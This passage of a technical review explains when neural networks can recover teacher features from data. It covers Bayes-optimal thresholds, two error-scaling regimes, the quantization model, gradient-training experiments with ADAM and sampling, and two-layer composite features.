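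$$\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\lambda_\sigma,\qquad \lambda_\sigma=\min_{0<q<1}\frac{-q-\ln(1-q)}{g(q)} .$$

The constant $\lambda_\sigma$ is the smallest signal-to-noise ratio at which the gain from some positive overlap makes up for the penalty on alignment, and it depends only on the activation function. For the cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ it is about 1.46. For tanh(2x) it is about 19, mainly because the higher-order terms that identify a feature have a variance of only 0.103.

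The condition needs some care when many features have the same strength. With equal readouts, the cubic activation and noise variance 0.1, it gives $1.46\times1.1\approx1.60$ examples per weight, whereas the previous section's table gives 1.28. In between, the fixed-point equations have a solution with no features learned and another with all of them learned, since features that appear together lower the noise for one another. Nguyen and Barbier propose choosing the solution that maximises

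$$-\frac nd\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)+\sum_i\big[q_i+\ln(1-q_i)\big],$$

which reproduces the earlier value for equal readouts. They call this function "an educated guess", because the leave-one-out argument cannot produce it. In all their own experiments the equations had a single solution.

### A worked example

For the cubic activation, $m(\lambda)$ is the value of $q$ that maximises $\lambda q^3+q+\ln(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=0$ or $q(1-q)=1/(3\lambda)$, and the larger root of the second equation is

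$$q=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-\frac{4}{3\lambda}}\right).$$

This root first appears at $\lambda=4/3$, but zero overlap scores higher up to the threshold, $\lambda_\sigma\approx1.456$, where the root is about 0.645.

Now suppose the teacher has very many features with readouts proportional to $1/i$, and the noise variance is 0.1. Since $\sum 1/i^2=\pi^2/6$, the normalised squared readouts are $v_i^2\approx0.608/i^2$. Feature $K$ reaches its threshold when

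$$\frac nd=\frac{1.456}{0.608}\,K^2\,(0.1+\varepsilon)\approx2.39\,K^2\,(0.1+\varepsilon).$$

For $K=10$, feature 10 is exactly at the threshold, and feature $i$ has $(10/i)^2$ times its signal-to-noise ratio. The formula for $q$ then gives an overlap of 0.998 for feature 1, 0.94 for feature 5 and 0.75 for feature 9. The nine learned features leave 0.038 of the variance unexplained, and the unlearned features account for another 0.064. The total is $\varepsilon\approx0.102$, so $n/d\approx2.39\times100\times0.202\approx48$.

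| Feature | Squared readout | Remaining error $\varepsilon$ | $n/d$ at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0061 | 0.102 | 48 |
| 30 | 0.00068 | 0.034 | 289 |
| 100 | 0.000061 | 0.010 | 2,641 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000061 | 0.001 | 242,000 |

With 1,000 input dimensions, feature 10 would appear at about 48,000 examples and feature 100 at about 2.6 million.

Feature 100 has a hundredth of the squared readout of feature 10 but needs only 55 times as much data, because by the time it appears the student has learned 99 features and the total noise has dropped from 0.202 to 0.110. Features learned earlier also help feature 10, which would need $n/d\approx263$ instead of 48 if the student had learned none of the others.

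The label noise of 0.1 sets a limit to this help. In this example the remaining error is about $1.03/K$ when feature $K$ appears, so the threshold is roughly

$$\frac nd\approx0.24\,K^2+2.5\,K .$$

The first term comes from the label noise and the second from the other features. They are equal at about $K=10$. Far beyond that point, the label noise dominates and the data requirement is nearly proportional to $1/v_i^2$. For example, feature 1,000 needs 92 times as much data as feature 100. To predict the ratio of two features' data requirements, one therefore needs to know both the ratio of their strengths and how much of the unexplained variation will disappear as the student learns.

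### Effective width and the two error laws

Nguyen and Barbier call the number of features above the threshold the effective width, $k_c$. If a teacher has thousands of hidden neurons but only ten are recoverable from the available data, then for learning it behaves like a ten-neuron teacher with noisier labels. The added noise variance is the combined variance of the unrecoverable features, $g(1)\sum_{j>k_c}v_j^2$. They argue that the full and reduced teachers have the same Bayes-optimal error. This also helps explain why narrower students trained with the ADAM optimiser can outperform full-width ones.

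Each unlearned feature adds an amount proportional to $v_i^2$ to the prediction error, while each learned feature adds an amount of order $d/n$, whatever its strength. In the example above, just before feature 10 is learned, features 1 to 9 each contribute between 0.0042 and 0.0043. The student's estimate of feature 1 is much more precise than its estimate of feature 9, but errors in feature 1 affect the prediction more because its readout is larger, and the two effects nearly cancel.

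For readouts proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, these contributions lead to two laws:

$$k_c\propto\left(\frac nd\right)^{1/(2\beta)},\quad \varepsilon\propto n^{-(1-1/(2\beta))}\qquad\text{while } n\ll k^{2\beta}d,$$

$$k_c=k,\quad \varepsilon\propto n^{-1}\qquad\text{once } n\gg k^{2\beta}d .$$

The first law describes the feature-learning regime, in which more data improves the student's estimates of the features it has found and lets it find new ones. The second describes the refinement regime, in which the student has found every feature and more data only improves its estimates. With $\beta=1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable features and halves the error in the feature-learning regime, while in the refinement regime it cuts the error to a quarter. For a teacher with 100 features and the noise level of the example, the refinement regime begins at around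 $n/d=2{,}600$.

When $\beta$ is below 1/2, the readouts fall off so slowly that the weakest features have similar strengths. Many of them then become recoverable within a narrow range of data sizes, and the error drops steeply just before the refinement regime begins. How quickly the readouts fall off also determines how much of a wide teacher a student can recover when $n$ is proportional to $d^2$:

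| Readouts | Recoverable features | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | proportional to $d$ | stays constant as $d$ grows |
| Proportional to $1/i$ | proportional to $\sqrt d$ | proportional to $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Falling exponentially | proportional to $\ln d$ | proportional to $(\ln d)/d$ |
| Only a few non-zero | a fixed number | proportional to $1/d$ |

A student can therefore predict the labels very accurately even when it cannot recover most of the teacher's features. With readouts proportional to $1/i$, the unrecovered features make up nearly all of the total but together hardly affect the labels. Good test performance in this setting shows that the student has learned the strong features, but gives little information about whether it has learned a particular weak one.

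The error curve also looks smooth even though the network learns each feature abruptly. When there are many features, each one reduces the error only slightly, so the sum looks like a smooth power law. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, where they followed a student network during training instead of changing the size of its data set.

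There are proofs for two related models, whereas Nguyen and Barbier's arguments are heuristic. In *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) studied teachers with a fixed number of features in a very large input space, whose activation functions have the non-zero quadratic term that Nguyen and Barbier exclude. They proved that for $\beta>1/2$ the Bayes-optimal learner first detects feature $i$ when $n/d$ is proportional to $i^{2\beta}$, and that the error in recovering the features follows the same two laws. The exponents therefore do not seem to depend on the shape of the individual transitions.

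Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, proved a similar result for a specific algorithm and a target with an extra layer. The algorithm builds a large matrix from the data and takes its leading eigenvectors as estimates of the features. Each feature adds a spike to the matrix whose height equals the feature's strength, and random sampling adds noise that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The algorithm can detect a feature once its spike rises above the noise, so the amount of data needed is proportional to one over the feature's squared strength. In their simulations, the transitions were smoother than in the infinite-size theory, as expected for finite networks.

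The order in which features emerge is less robust than the exponents. In Nguyen and Barbier's model, all features pass through the same activation function, so they differ only in strength. Defilippis and colleagues allow each feature its own function and point out that a strong feature whose function has an unfavourable shape can then emerge from their algorithm after a weaker one.

### Learning discrete units in order of use

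The idea that smooth improvement consists of many small jumps is older than these calculations. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units called quanta, which might be facts or small algorithms, and that each is either learned or not. In their model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and how often predictions need each one follows a power law.

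Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network learns a quantum once its training set contains some fixed number $\tau$ of examples that use it. If a fraction $p_i\propto i^{-(a+1)}$ of examples use quantum $i$, a training set of $D$ examples contains $Dp_i$ of them. The last quantum learned is then the one with $Dp_i=\tau$, so the number of learned quanta grows as $D^{1/(a+1)}$ and the excess error falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$.

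These are the exponents of Nguyen and Barbier's feature-learning regime if one replaces the frequency $p_i$ with the squared readout $v_i^2$ and sets $a+1=2\beta$. The quantization model assumes the discreteness and the ordering, whereas in the teacher-student model both follow from the calculation. In the quantization model, each quantum needs a fixed number of relevant examples regardless of what else the network has learned, but in the teacher-student model every feature affects every label, so the number of examples a feature needs depends on the noise from all the features still unlearned.

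Michaud and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 500 artificial subtasks that occurred with power-law frequencies. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. They trained networks on fixed data sets of between 10,000 and 5 million examples, so the experiment tested the effect of data size as well as training time. The networks failed at each subtask below a rough data size and succeeded above it, and they learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The average error followed a smooth power law.

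The results on real language were less clear-cut. In the Pythia family of language models, which differ in size, the error on a typical token fell at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, which would explain the pattern, but so would gradual learning. The experiment also provides little evidence about data thresholds, because it varied model size while keeping the amount of training text roughly constant.

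Both theories also assume that the units contribute independently. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization hypothesis for this assumption, which ignores how skills depend and build on one another. Nguyen and Barbier acknowledge a similar simplification in their model, whose teacher adds up separate contributions from its features.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) shows how dependencies between tasks can change the order in which a network learns them. With 64 independent tasks, each to compute the parity of two bits, the network learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time. The average error fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the transition on a typical task.

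Minniti and colleagues then paired tasks so that the answer to each "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" task with a new parity. When the child tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were 5 times as frequent, it learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent's answer. Minniti and colleagues explain the order by how often a computation is needed and how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. The frequency corresponds to readout strength, but the difficulty has no counterpart in Nguyen and Barbier's formula. The experiments measured when the network learned each task within a training run, so they support the claim about order but do not test how much data is needed.

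### Limits of the formula

The most restrictive assumption is that the activation function has no quadratic term. This makes the transitions discontinuous and excludes ReLU, which has no transition in the one-feature problem. With many features and unequal readouts, though, the approximate theory of Barbier and colleagues predicts successive transitions for ReLU. Nguyen and Barbier expect their error laws to hold for activation functions with a quadratic term too, but their threshold formula does not cover them.

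The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussian numbers, and the features are orthogonal. In text or images, features overlap and occur together, so a student neuron could partly align with the wrong feature. The leave-one-out argument relies on student neurons having almost no overlap with the wrong teacher neurons. Nguyen and Barbier prove this for equal readouts and assume it for unequal ones. They also assume that the combined effect of the other features is Gaussian. This is plausible when many small features remain, but less so for the first few features in a steep hierarchy, because each accounts for a large share of the labels.

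Nguyen and Barbier compared the formula with posterior sampling at $d=200$ and $k=100$, using readouts of similar size, power-law readouts and exponentially falling ones. The measured overlaps agreed well with the predicted curve in each case. But they started the sampler with the first $k_c$ rows of the weight matrix equal to the teacher's and the rest random, taking $k_c$ from the theory. As they acknowledge, this tests the predicted overlaps and errors but not the value of $k_c$.

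As with equal readouts, a sampler that starts at the right answer may stay there even when there is too little data to determine it. In the cubic example this could happen once $\lambda$ reaches $4/3$, about 8% below the true threshold. A row that starts at random can also miss a feature that the data do determine. The simulations therefore confirm how closely a student matches the features it has learned, but the number of features it can learn from a given data set comes from the calculation alone.

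## Whether gradient training finds the features at the predicted amount of data

Most of the simulations described so far started from the teacher's weights, but a practical learner starts from random weights and has to find the features itself. In May 2025 Barbier and colleagues tested several such learners on synthetic teachers with $d=150$ and $k=75$: posterior sampling from random starts, the mixture-only algorithm GAMP-RIE mentioned earlier, and students trained with ADAM, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

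### An algorithm that stops at mixtures

Maillard and colleagues devised GAMP-RIE for quadratic activation functions, and Barbier and colleagues extended it to others. The name combines generalised approximate message passing with a rotationally invariant estimator. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm takes the average label as the constant term and estimates $\mathbf s$, the weighted sum of the features, with a formula similar to ridge regression.
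2. It subtracts both contributions from the labels. This leaves the quadratic term and the higher-order terms, and it treats the latter as extra label noise.
3. It estimates $\mathbf M$. The quadratic term is linear in the entries of $\mathbf M$, so this is a regression with about $d^2/2$ unknowns. The algorithm alternates between fitting the entries to the labels and cleaning up the resulting matrix, which it does by keeping the eigenvectors and shrinking the eigenvalues.
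4. It predicts new labels from $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf M$.

The algorithm never estimates the rows of $\mathbf W$, so its error stays on the universal curve however much data it has. This curve is the best possible error for a learner that represents only mixtures. The algorithm is a useful baseline because its running time grows only polynomially with $d$. A trained network whose error is on the universal curve predicts no better than a method that contains no individual features.

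### Sampling and ADAM from random starts

The results depended strongly on the activation function and the readouts. The specialised curve in the table is the theoretical error of a learner that has recovered at least some of the features.

| Teacher | Sampling from a random start | ADAM |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, equal readouts | stays on the universal curve | close to the universal curve |
| tanh(2x), equal readouts | reaches the specialised curve | more than twice the error of a posterior draw |
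| tanh(2x), unequal readouts | slightly worse than the specialised curve | better than with equal readouts |
| Two-valued weights, readouts equal or $\pm1$ | does not specialise | not tested |

The comparison favors ADAM in two ways. Barbier and colleagues recorded each run's lowest test error during training. They also halved ADAM's error before comparing it with the theory, which is justified for posterior draws but not for ADAM. With ReLU and equal readouts, ADAM's halved error was close to the universal curve, so ADAM performed about as well as a random draw from the mixture-only solutions.

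The tanh result is the most favourable one for the theory. A sampler with no access to the teacher found the specialised solution, so the Bayes-optimal curve was accurate for that sampler. One likely reason tanh is easier than ReLU is that its higher-order terms, which distinguish features from blends, have about nine times as much variance.

With Gaussian readouts and plenty of data, ADAM's halved error was consistently below the universal curve. This suggests that ADAM had recovered some features, presumably those with the largest readouts. Barbier and colleagues consider their experiments with Gaussian readouts inconclusive about whether specialisation is computationally hard.

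Two-valued weights gave the worst results. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher. From random starts it got stuck among many poor solutions, and for some amounts of data it did worse than GAMP-RIE, even though it used the fact that every weight is $+1$ or $-1$, which GAMP-RIE ignores. Barbier and colleagues therefore asked whether GAMP-RIE might be the best polynomial-time method for such teachers, and thought it unlikely that a fast algorithm could improve on it without a strong hint about the teacher.

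### How training time grows with the dimension

A learner that stays on the universal curve might still specialise if it ran for longer. Barbier and colleagues measured how long specialisation takes as $d$ increases, with $k=d/2$.

For ADAM, they used ReLU teachers with a label noise variance of only 0.0001 and set $\alpha=5$. They calculated specialisation thresholds of 0.22 for equal readouts, 0.12 for readouts of $\pm1$ and 0.02 for Gaussian readouts. The first threshold is less than half the value of about 0.5 given earlier for the same noise level. Even by the earlier figure, the students had at least ten times as much data as the theory requires, so any remaining difficulty was one of optimisation.

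With equal readouts, the best mixture-only prediction has an error of about 0.0122, not counting label noise, and the Bayes-optimal prediction about 0.00001. Barbier and colleagues counted the gradient updates until the test error fell below 0.012, 0.010 or 0.008. They tried many batch sizes for each dimension and kept the fastest. Students that passed the chosen level went on to reach nearly the specialised error.

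The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments used a polynomial activation function with quadratic and cubic terms, a noise variance of 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, which is 3 to 50 times the calculated thresholds. They measured how many steps it took for the student's estimate of $\mathbf M$ to agree with the teacher's more closely than a mixture-only learner's can. With equal readouts, for example, mixture-only agreement is at most 0.883, and the specialised value is 0.941.

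They then fitted two curves to the times, an exponential $e^{ad+b}$ and a power law $ad^b$. The table gives the range of the $\chi^2$ statistic over the three levels tested in each case, where a lower value means a better fit.

| Method and readouts | Exponential fit | Power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| ADAM, equal | 5.6–21.1 | 26.5–61.1 |
| ADAM, $\pm1$ | 4.5–12.7 | 12.0–17.4 |
| ADAM, Gaussian | 0.8–3.0 | 0.6–2.3 |
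| Monte Carlo, equal | 1.1–2.2 | 6.4–8.0 |
| Monte Carlo, $\pm1$ | 1.7–2.1 | 7.7–8.6 |
| Monte Carlo, Gaussian | 0.3–0.7 | 0.4–0.6 |

For equal and $\pm1$ readouts, the exponential fits better at every level and for both methods. The ADAM error curves are consistent with this. They stay on a long plateau at about twice the universal error, as expected for a single mixture-only solution, and then drop. The plateau gets longer as $d$ increases. For Gaussian readouts, the two fits are about equally good, and the error falls more smoothly.

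These fits used networks of moderate size, so they favour exponential growth over a power law but don't establish it for large $d$. Barbier and colleagues also fixed the student's readouts to the teacher's values, which may explain some of the slowness they measured in 2025. Fixing the readouts makes no difference to a Bayes-optimal learner in a large network, but in their 2026 experiments Nguyen and Barbier found that it made ADAM do worse, because the student was more likely to get stuck in a local minimum. When the readouts could change during training, the student escaped more easily and still recovered the teacher's readouts.

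### Students narrower than the teacher

Nguyen and Barbier used ADAM to train student networks on data from a teacher network with $k=100$ features in $d=200$ dimensions. The activation function was tanh(2x), the noise variance was 0.01, and the teacher's readout weight for feature $i$ was proportional to $1/i$. The students had 10 to 100 neurons and learned their own readout weights.

With 40,000 examples, or two per teacher weight, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. By the threshold formula in the previous section, a little over 20 of the 100 features are recoverable from this much data. A full-width student has nearly 80 more neurons than there are recoverable features, and the extra neurons can fit the noise in the training labels. The Bayes-optimal learner avoids this problem at any width because it averages over all the directions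 an unrecovered feature might have, and their contributions cancel out. A single trained network does not average in this way, so limiting its width helps.

Below the best width, the error fell roughly as $k_s^{1-2\beta}$ as the student's width $k_s$ grew, which is $1/k_s$ for this teacher. This is the combined strength of the features that a student with $k_s$ neurons is too narrow to represent.

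Nguyen and Barbier then varied the amount of data for students of three widths: the teacher's full width, the effective width from the theory, and the best width in a grid search. For students near the effective width, the error followed both predicted laws, falling as $n^{-1/2}$ while the student was still finding new features and as $n^{-1}$ afterwards. They repeated the experiment with a steeper hierarchy of features, $\beta=1.2$, for which the first exponent should be $-7/12$.

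The one clear deviation from the theory came with large data sets, where every feature should be recoverable but ADAM never learned the weakest 5% or so. Missing these features hardly affects prediction at first, since the five weakest add only about 0.00003 to the error by the formula for unlearned features. But this amount does not shrink with more data, while the error from the other 95 falls as $1/n$, so the total error eventually levels off.

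### A higher threshold for ADAM?

To explain why ADAM reproduces the exponents, Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that it learns features by the same rule as the Bayes-optimal learner but with a larger constant. Feature $i$ would appear once

$$\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}>\lambda_\sigma^{\rm algo},\qquad \lambda_\sigma^{\rm algo}\ge\lambda_\sigma .$$

If the two constants differ by a fixed factor $c$, every feature needs about $c$ times as much data at a given level of noise. The number of learned features still grows as $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$, and the error exponents stay the same.

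The measured exponents support this conjecture, and so does a theoretical result for a teacher with a single feature. In that problem, an algorithm called approximate message passing is known to behave like the Bayes-optimal learner but with higher thresholds. Nguyen and Barbier also give a reason to expect some gap. With a cubic activation function and a lot of noise, finding one feature is equivalent to tensor PCA of order three, the problem of finding a direction hidden in a noisy three-dimensional array of numbers. All known fast methods for this problem need a stronger signal than is needed in principle.

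In tensor PCA, though, the gap widens as the dimension increases, so the factor $c$ may depend on $d$. The ADAM experiments all used $d=200$, so they can't show whether it does. If $c$ depended on $d$ but was the same for every feature, the exponents in $n$ would not change. The matched exponents are therefore compatible with the 2025 finding that specialisation becomes much harder in larger networks.

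A larger constant also does not obviously explain the missing 5%. Nguyen and Barbier consider two possible causes, an algorithmic threshold and the training procedure (the number of passes, the learning rate and the rescaling of the weights after each pass), and say that their experiments do not distinguish between them. However, feature 100's squared readout is only about 10% smaller than feature 95's, so if the constant were the only obstacle, ADAM should need only about 11% more data to learn feature 100 than feature 95. If the last few features stay missing over a much wider range of data sizes, the training procedure is the more likely cause.

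### A threshold derived for gradient descent itself

In networks with only a few hidden features, theorists can calculate a data threshold for gradient descent directly. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) keeps the numbers of hidden directions and student neurons fixed while $d$ grows, with $n$ proportional to $d$, and measures the amount of data by $\delta=n/d$. Gradient descent trains only the student's inner weights and uses the whole data set at every step.

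They divide the hidden directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is easy if the labels, perhaps after some transformation, correlate with the input's projection onto it. If the label is the square of the projection, it doesn't depend on the projection's sign, so no transformation of the label correlates with the projection and the direction is hard. When two features contribute symmetrically to the label, their sum is typically easy and their difference hard. Gradient descent can then learn the sum in a few steps, but it cannot separate the two features until it also learns the difference, which is a small-scale version of the blended stage.

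Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the student's overlap with the hard directions is still close to zero if $d$ is large. By then the gradient has become small, and progress depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. For a student with one neuron it has the form

$$\mathbf H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\mathbf x_i\mathbf x_i^{\top},$$

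where the number $g_i$ depends on the $i$-th label and the student's current output. An eigenvector of $\mathbf H$ with a negative eigenvalue is a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent tends to move along it.

Because the data set is finite, most of the eigenvalues are spread over a continuous band even if $\mathbf H$ contains no information about the features. Gradient descent can detect a hard direction if it produces a separate eigenvalue below the band. Let $G$ be a random variable with the distribution of the $g_i$, and let $V$ be the input's projection onto the hard direction. The band is described by a function $\alpha(z)$ that satisfies the first equation below, and a separate eigenvalue $z$ has to satisfy the second:

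$$z+\frac1{\alpha(z)}=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\delta\,G}{\delta+G\,\alpha(z)}\right],\qquad z=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\delta\,G\,V^2}{\delta+G\,\alpha(z)}\right].$$

The right-hand sides differ only by the factor $V^2$, which averages 1. If $G$ and $V$ were independent, the right-hand sides would be equal, and the second equation would have no solution. A separate eigenvalue exists only if the curvature depends on the hidden projection strongly enough to stand out from the sampling noise. The threshold $\delta_{\rm NN}$, calculated for late times in the first phase of training, is the smallest $\delta$ at which the second equation has a negative solution below the band.

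Montanari and Wang worked this out for noiseless phase retrieval, in which the label is the square of one hidden projection. The second activation function in the table is $9(1-e^{-x^2/9})$, which is close to $x^2$ near zero.

| Method | Threshold $n/d$ |
|---|---|
| Best polynomial-time method | 0.5 |
| Gradient descent, one neuron with the quadratic-like function | 3.6 |
| Gradient descent, one neuron with GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU | 6.0 |

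For this target, 0.5 is also the information-theoretic threshold. A GeLU neuron in 1,000 dimensions therefore needs about 6,000 examples to find a direction that a better algorithm could find with about 500. The better algorithm also looks for a separate eigenvalue in a weighted sum of the matrices $\mathbf x_i\mathbf x_i^\top$, but it chooses the weights that make this eigenvalue easiest to detect. In gradient descent, the weights depend on the loss function, the activation function and the course of training, and are generally not optimal.

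In simulations with $d$ between 1,000 and 4,000 and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around the calculated thresholds. This agreement matters because the proof covers only the Hessian. Montanari and Wang assume without proof that a separate negative eigenvalue leads gradient descent to the feature later in training.

The threshold also depends on the student's width. With five GeLU neurons instead of one, the transition in the simulations fell from about 6 to about 3.5. Montanari and Wang could not tell whether it would keep falling in wider networks. When they increased width and dimension together, from 4 neurons in 400 dimensions to 12 neurons in 1,200, it rose slightly.

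Training time also depends on the amount of data. With $d=5{,}000$, a GeLU neuron failed to learn the feature at $\delta=5$ but learned it after about 300 steps at $\delta=10$ and about 100 at $\delta=15$. The neuron first overfitted the training data, and its test error fell only later, a pattern known as grokking. The delay grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches the threshold from above, because the separate eigenvalue moves closer to the band. A run that stops after 100 steps at $\delta=10$ would look the same as one with too little data. Locating a data threshold therefore requires training for longest just above it.

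### Starting weights

Starting weights can change the data requirement as much as architecture does. When Montanari and Wang started the GeLU neuron from the best available spectral estimate of the hidden direction instead of a random direction, it succeeded with about a fifth of the data.

The starting weights can also determine whether neurons specialise at all. Goldt and colleagues had found that students specialise with sigmoidal activation functions but not with ReLU. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed this result in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* by changing the initial weights. Neurons in their ReLU student matched individual teacher neurons, while their sigmoidal student represented each teacher neuron with several of its own.

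They explain this with a simplified network that has two hidden neurons, no activation function and a single pattern to learn. Each neuron has an output weight $h$ and a vector of input weights $\mathbf w$. The imbalance $\lambda=h^2-\|\mathbf w\|^2$ stays constant throughout training, and the neuron's learning speed is proportional to

$$\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. With $s=1$, a neuron with an imbalance of 3 learns about 1.8 times as fast as a balanced one. As the faster neuron learns, it leaves less of the pattern unexplained, which slows down the other. If it finishes before the other has properly started, it represents the whole pattern alone. If their imbalances are similar, they share it.

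Jarvis and colleagues also varied the scale of the initial weights in variational autoencoders, networks that compress inputs and reconstruct them. Networks with larger initial weights were worse at representing separate factors of the data with separate units, but their reconstruction error hardly changed, so test error alone would not have revealed the difference.

Jarvis and colleagues use "specialisation" in a slightly different sense from the Bayes-optimal theory. Two of their student neurons that share one teacher neuron may both point in its direction, so the student has recovered the feature but stored it twice. In the Bayes-optimal theory, an unspecialised student has almost no overlap with any single feature. Their results therefore do not contradict the data thresholds, but they mean that a researcher who finds a concept spread over several neurons cannot conclude that the network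 had too little data.

### Using a Bayes-optimal threshold to predict what a network has learned

A Bayes-optimal threshold is a lower bound on the data that a training method needs for a typical teacher, provided the threshold's assumptions hold. ADAM isn't given the noise level or the distribution of the teacher's weights, and lacking this information can't reduce the amount of data it needs. The thresholds calculated for wide networks are approximate, so results close to them are weak evidence either way.

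The bound assumes that the labelled examples are the student's only source of information about the particular teacher. Starting from weights trained on a related task would break this assumption. So would using inputs whose structure carries information about the features, which the theory's Gaussian inputs do not.

A threshold is therefore most useful for predicting that a feature is absent. If a network has had much less data than the bound requires, a probe that seems to detect the feature has probably found a mixture, or else the assumptions are wrong. We can't tell from the theory alone whether a network with more data than the bound requires has learned the feature. ReLU students with equal readouts can keep representing mixtures even with over ten times the required amount.

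In some cases the threshold is a useful prediction as well as a bound. For tanh with equal readouts, a sampler that started from random weights matched the Bayes-optimal error. For power-law readouts, ADAM matched the predicted exponents, so the theory may give the right ratios between the data requirements of different features even when it underestimates all of them. One could test this by measuring how much data ADAM needs for one feature, estimating $\lambda_\sigma^{\rm algo}$ from the result, and checking whether the same constant predicts how much data the other features need. The constant would need a new estimate for each activation function and training procedure, and probably for each network size.

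## Features built in several layers, and attention heads

In a network with one hidden layer, every feature is a direction in input space. A neuron in a later layer combines the outputs of earlier neurons, so its feature is a composite, like the red square built from "red" and "square" in the opening section. Can a network recover a composite feature before it recovers the components?

In October 2025 Barbier and colleagues studied a teacher with two hidden layers of widths $k_1$ and $k_2$:

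$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{k_2}v_i\,\sigma(a_i)+\sqrt\Delta\,z,\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_1}}\sum_{j=1}^{k_1}W_{ij}\,\sigma(\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf x).$$

The first-layer features are the directions $\mathbf w_j$. A second-layer feature is a row of the matrix $W$, which contains one second-layer neuron's weights on the outputs of the first-layer neurons. The student has the same shape as the teacher. The theory here assumes an activation function without a quadratic term. The experiments use tanh(2x), rescaled so that a neuron's output has variance 1.

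### What the labels reveal about each layer

The activation function has a linear part, $\mu_1x$, and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part of the second layer simply adds up first-layer neurons. Its contribution to the label is

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt{k_1}}\sum_j u_j\,\sigma(\mathbf w_j\cdot\mathbf x),\qquad u_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_2}}\sum_i v_iW_{ij}.$$

This is a network with one hidden layer, in which $u_j$ acts as the readout of first-layer feature $j$. Each $u_j$ is a sum of many random weights, so the readouts are Gaussian even when all the $v_i$ are equal. Some first-layer features therefore affect the labels strongly and others hardly at all.

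The linear part of the first layer gives a student a shortcut to learning the composite. If the first-layer neurons were purely linear, $a_i$ would depend on the input only through one direction, the weighted sum $\sum_jW_{ij}\mathbf w_j$. These sums are the rows of the product of the two weight matrices. A student can partly learn this product without knowing its factors, as the opening section mentioned.

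The Hermite coefficients of tanh(2x) give the size of each contribution.

| Part of the label | Share of the noiseless variance | What a student must know |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the input | 70% | one weighted sum of all the features |
| Nonlinear part of the first layer, passed on linearly | 14% | the first-layer features |
| Nonlinear part of the second layer | 16% | the product for about half of it, both layers for the rest |

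Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_{21}$ be the student's overlaps with the first layer, the second layer and the product. If we ignore differences between neurons, the student accounts for

$$g\big(\mu_1^2\,q_{21}+q_2\,g(q_1)\big)$$

of the variance in the last row, where $g$ is the sum over higher-order Hermite terms from the one-layer theory. The second-layer overlap appears only multiplied by $g(q_1)$. A student that does not know the components gains nothing from knowing how the teacher combines them, so $q_2$ stays at zero until $q_1$ is positive. The product has no such restriction.

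In principle, a student can learn the overall direction of a composite before it learns either layer. The equations have a solution with a positive product overlap and zero overlap with both layers. In the experiments' settings, it appears as a metastable solution, where a student could stay for a while even though another solution has a higher free entropy.

### From the first layer to the second

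Barbier and colleagues tested the theory on a network with $d=200$, $k_1=k_2=100$ and 30,000 inner weights, using noise variance 0.2. For each setting, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 20 data sets, starting from the teacher's weights.

The first layer specialised first, starting with the features that had the largest effective readouts. With equal readouts $v_i$, the second layer and the product then appeared together in a sharp transition near $\alpha=n/d^2=2.8$, or about 112,000 examples. With Gaussian readouts, the second-layer transition was smoother but happened at about the same amount of data. Overlap appeared first in the weights connecting second-layer neurons with large readouts to first-layer neurons with large effective readouts, then spread to the other weights. The measured overlaps followed the same pattern at $\alpha=1.75$, 2.75 and 3.75.

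With enough data, even first-layer features with an effective readout of zero become recoverable, because they still affect the labels through the nonlinear part of the second layer. A student can use this nonlinear part once it has partly learned $W$. In a network with one hidden layer, a feature with no readout has no effect on the labels, so it cannot be recovered.

As with one hidden layer, these informed runs are a better test of the overlaps than of the location of the transitions. When started from random weights at $\alpha=4$ with equal readouts, the sampler reached the fully specialised solution only in a small network with $d=50$. In larger networks it settled in a state where the first layer had specialised and the second had not. The theory predicts an error of 0.2 for this state, compared with about 0.3 for a student that has learned only the linear part.

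Students trained with ADAM did worse. As $d$ grew, they stopped at the error of the linear solution, although the label noise in these runs was only 0.0001. Barbier and colleagues do not know why ADAM did not reach the intermediate state. A network can therefore learn the components but not the composite, or learn neither, even when it has enough data for both.

### Deeper targets

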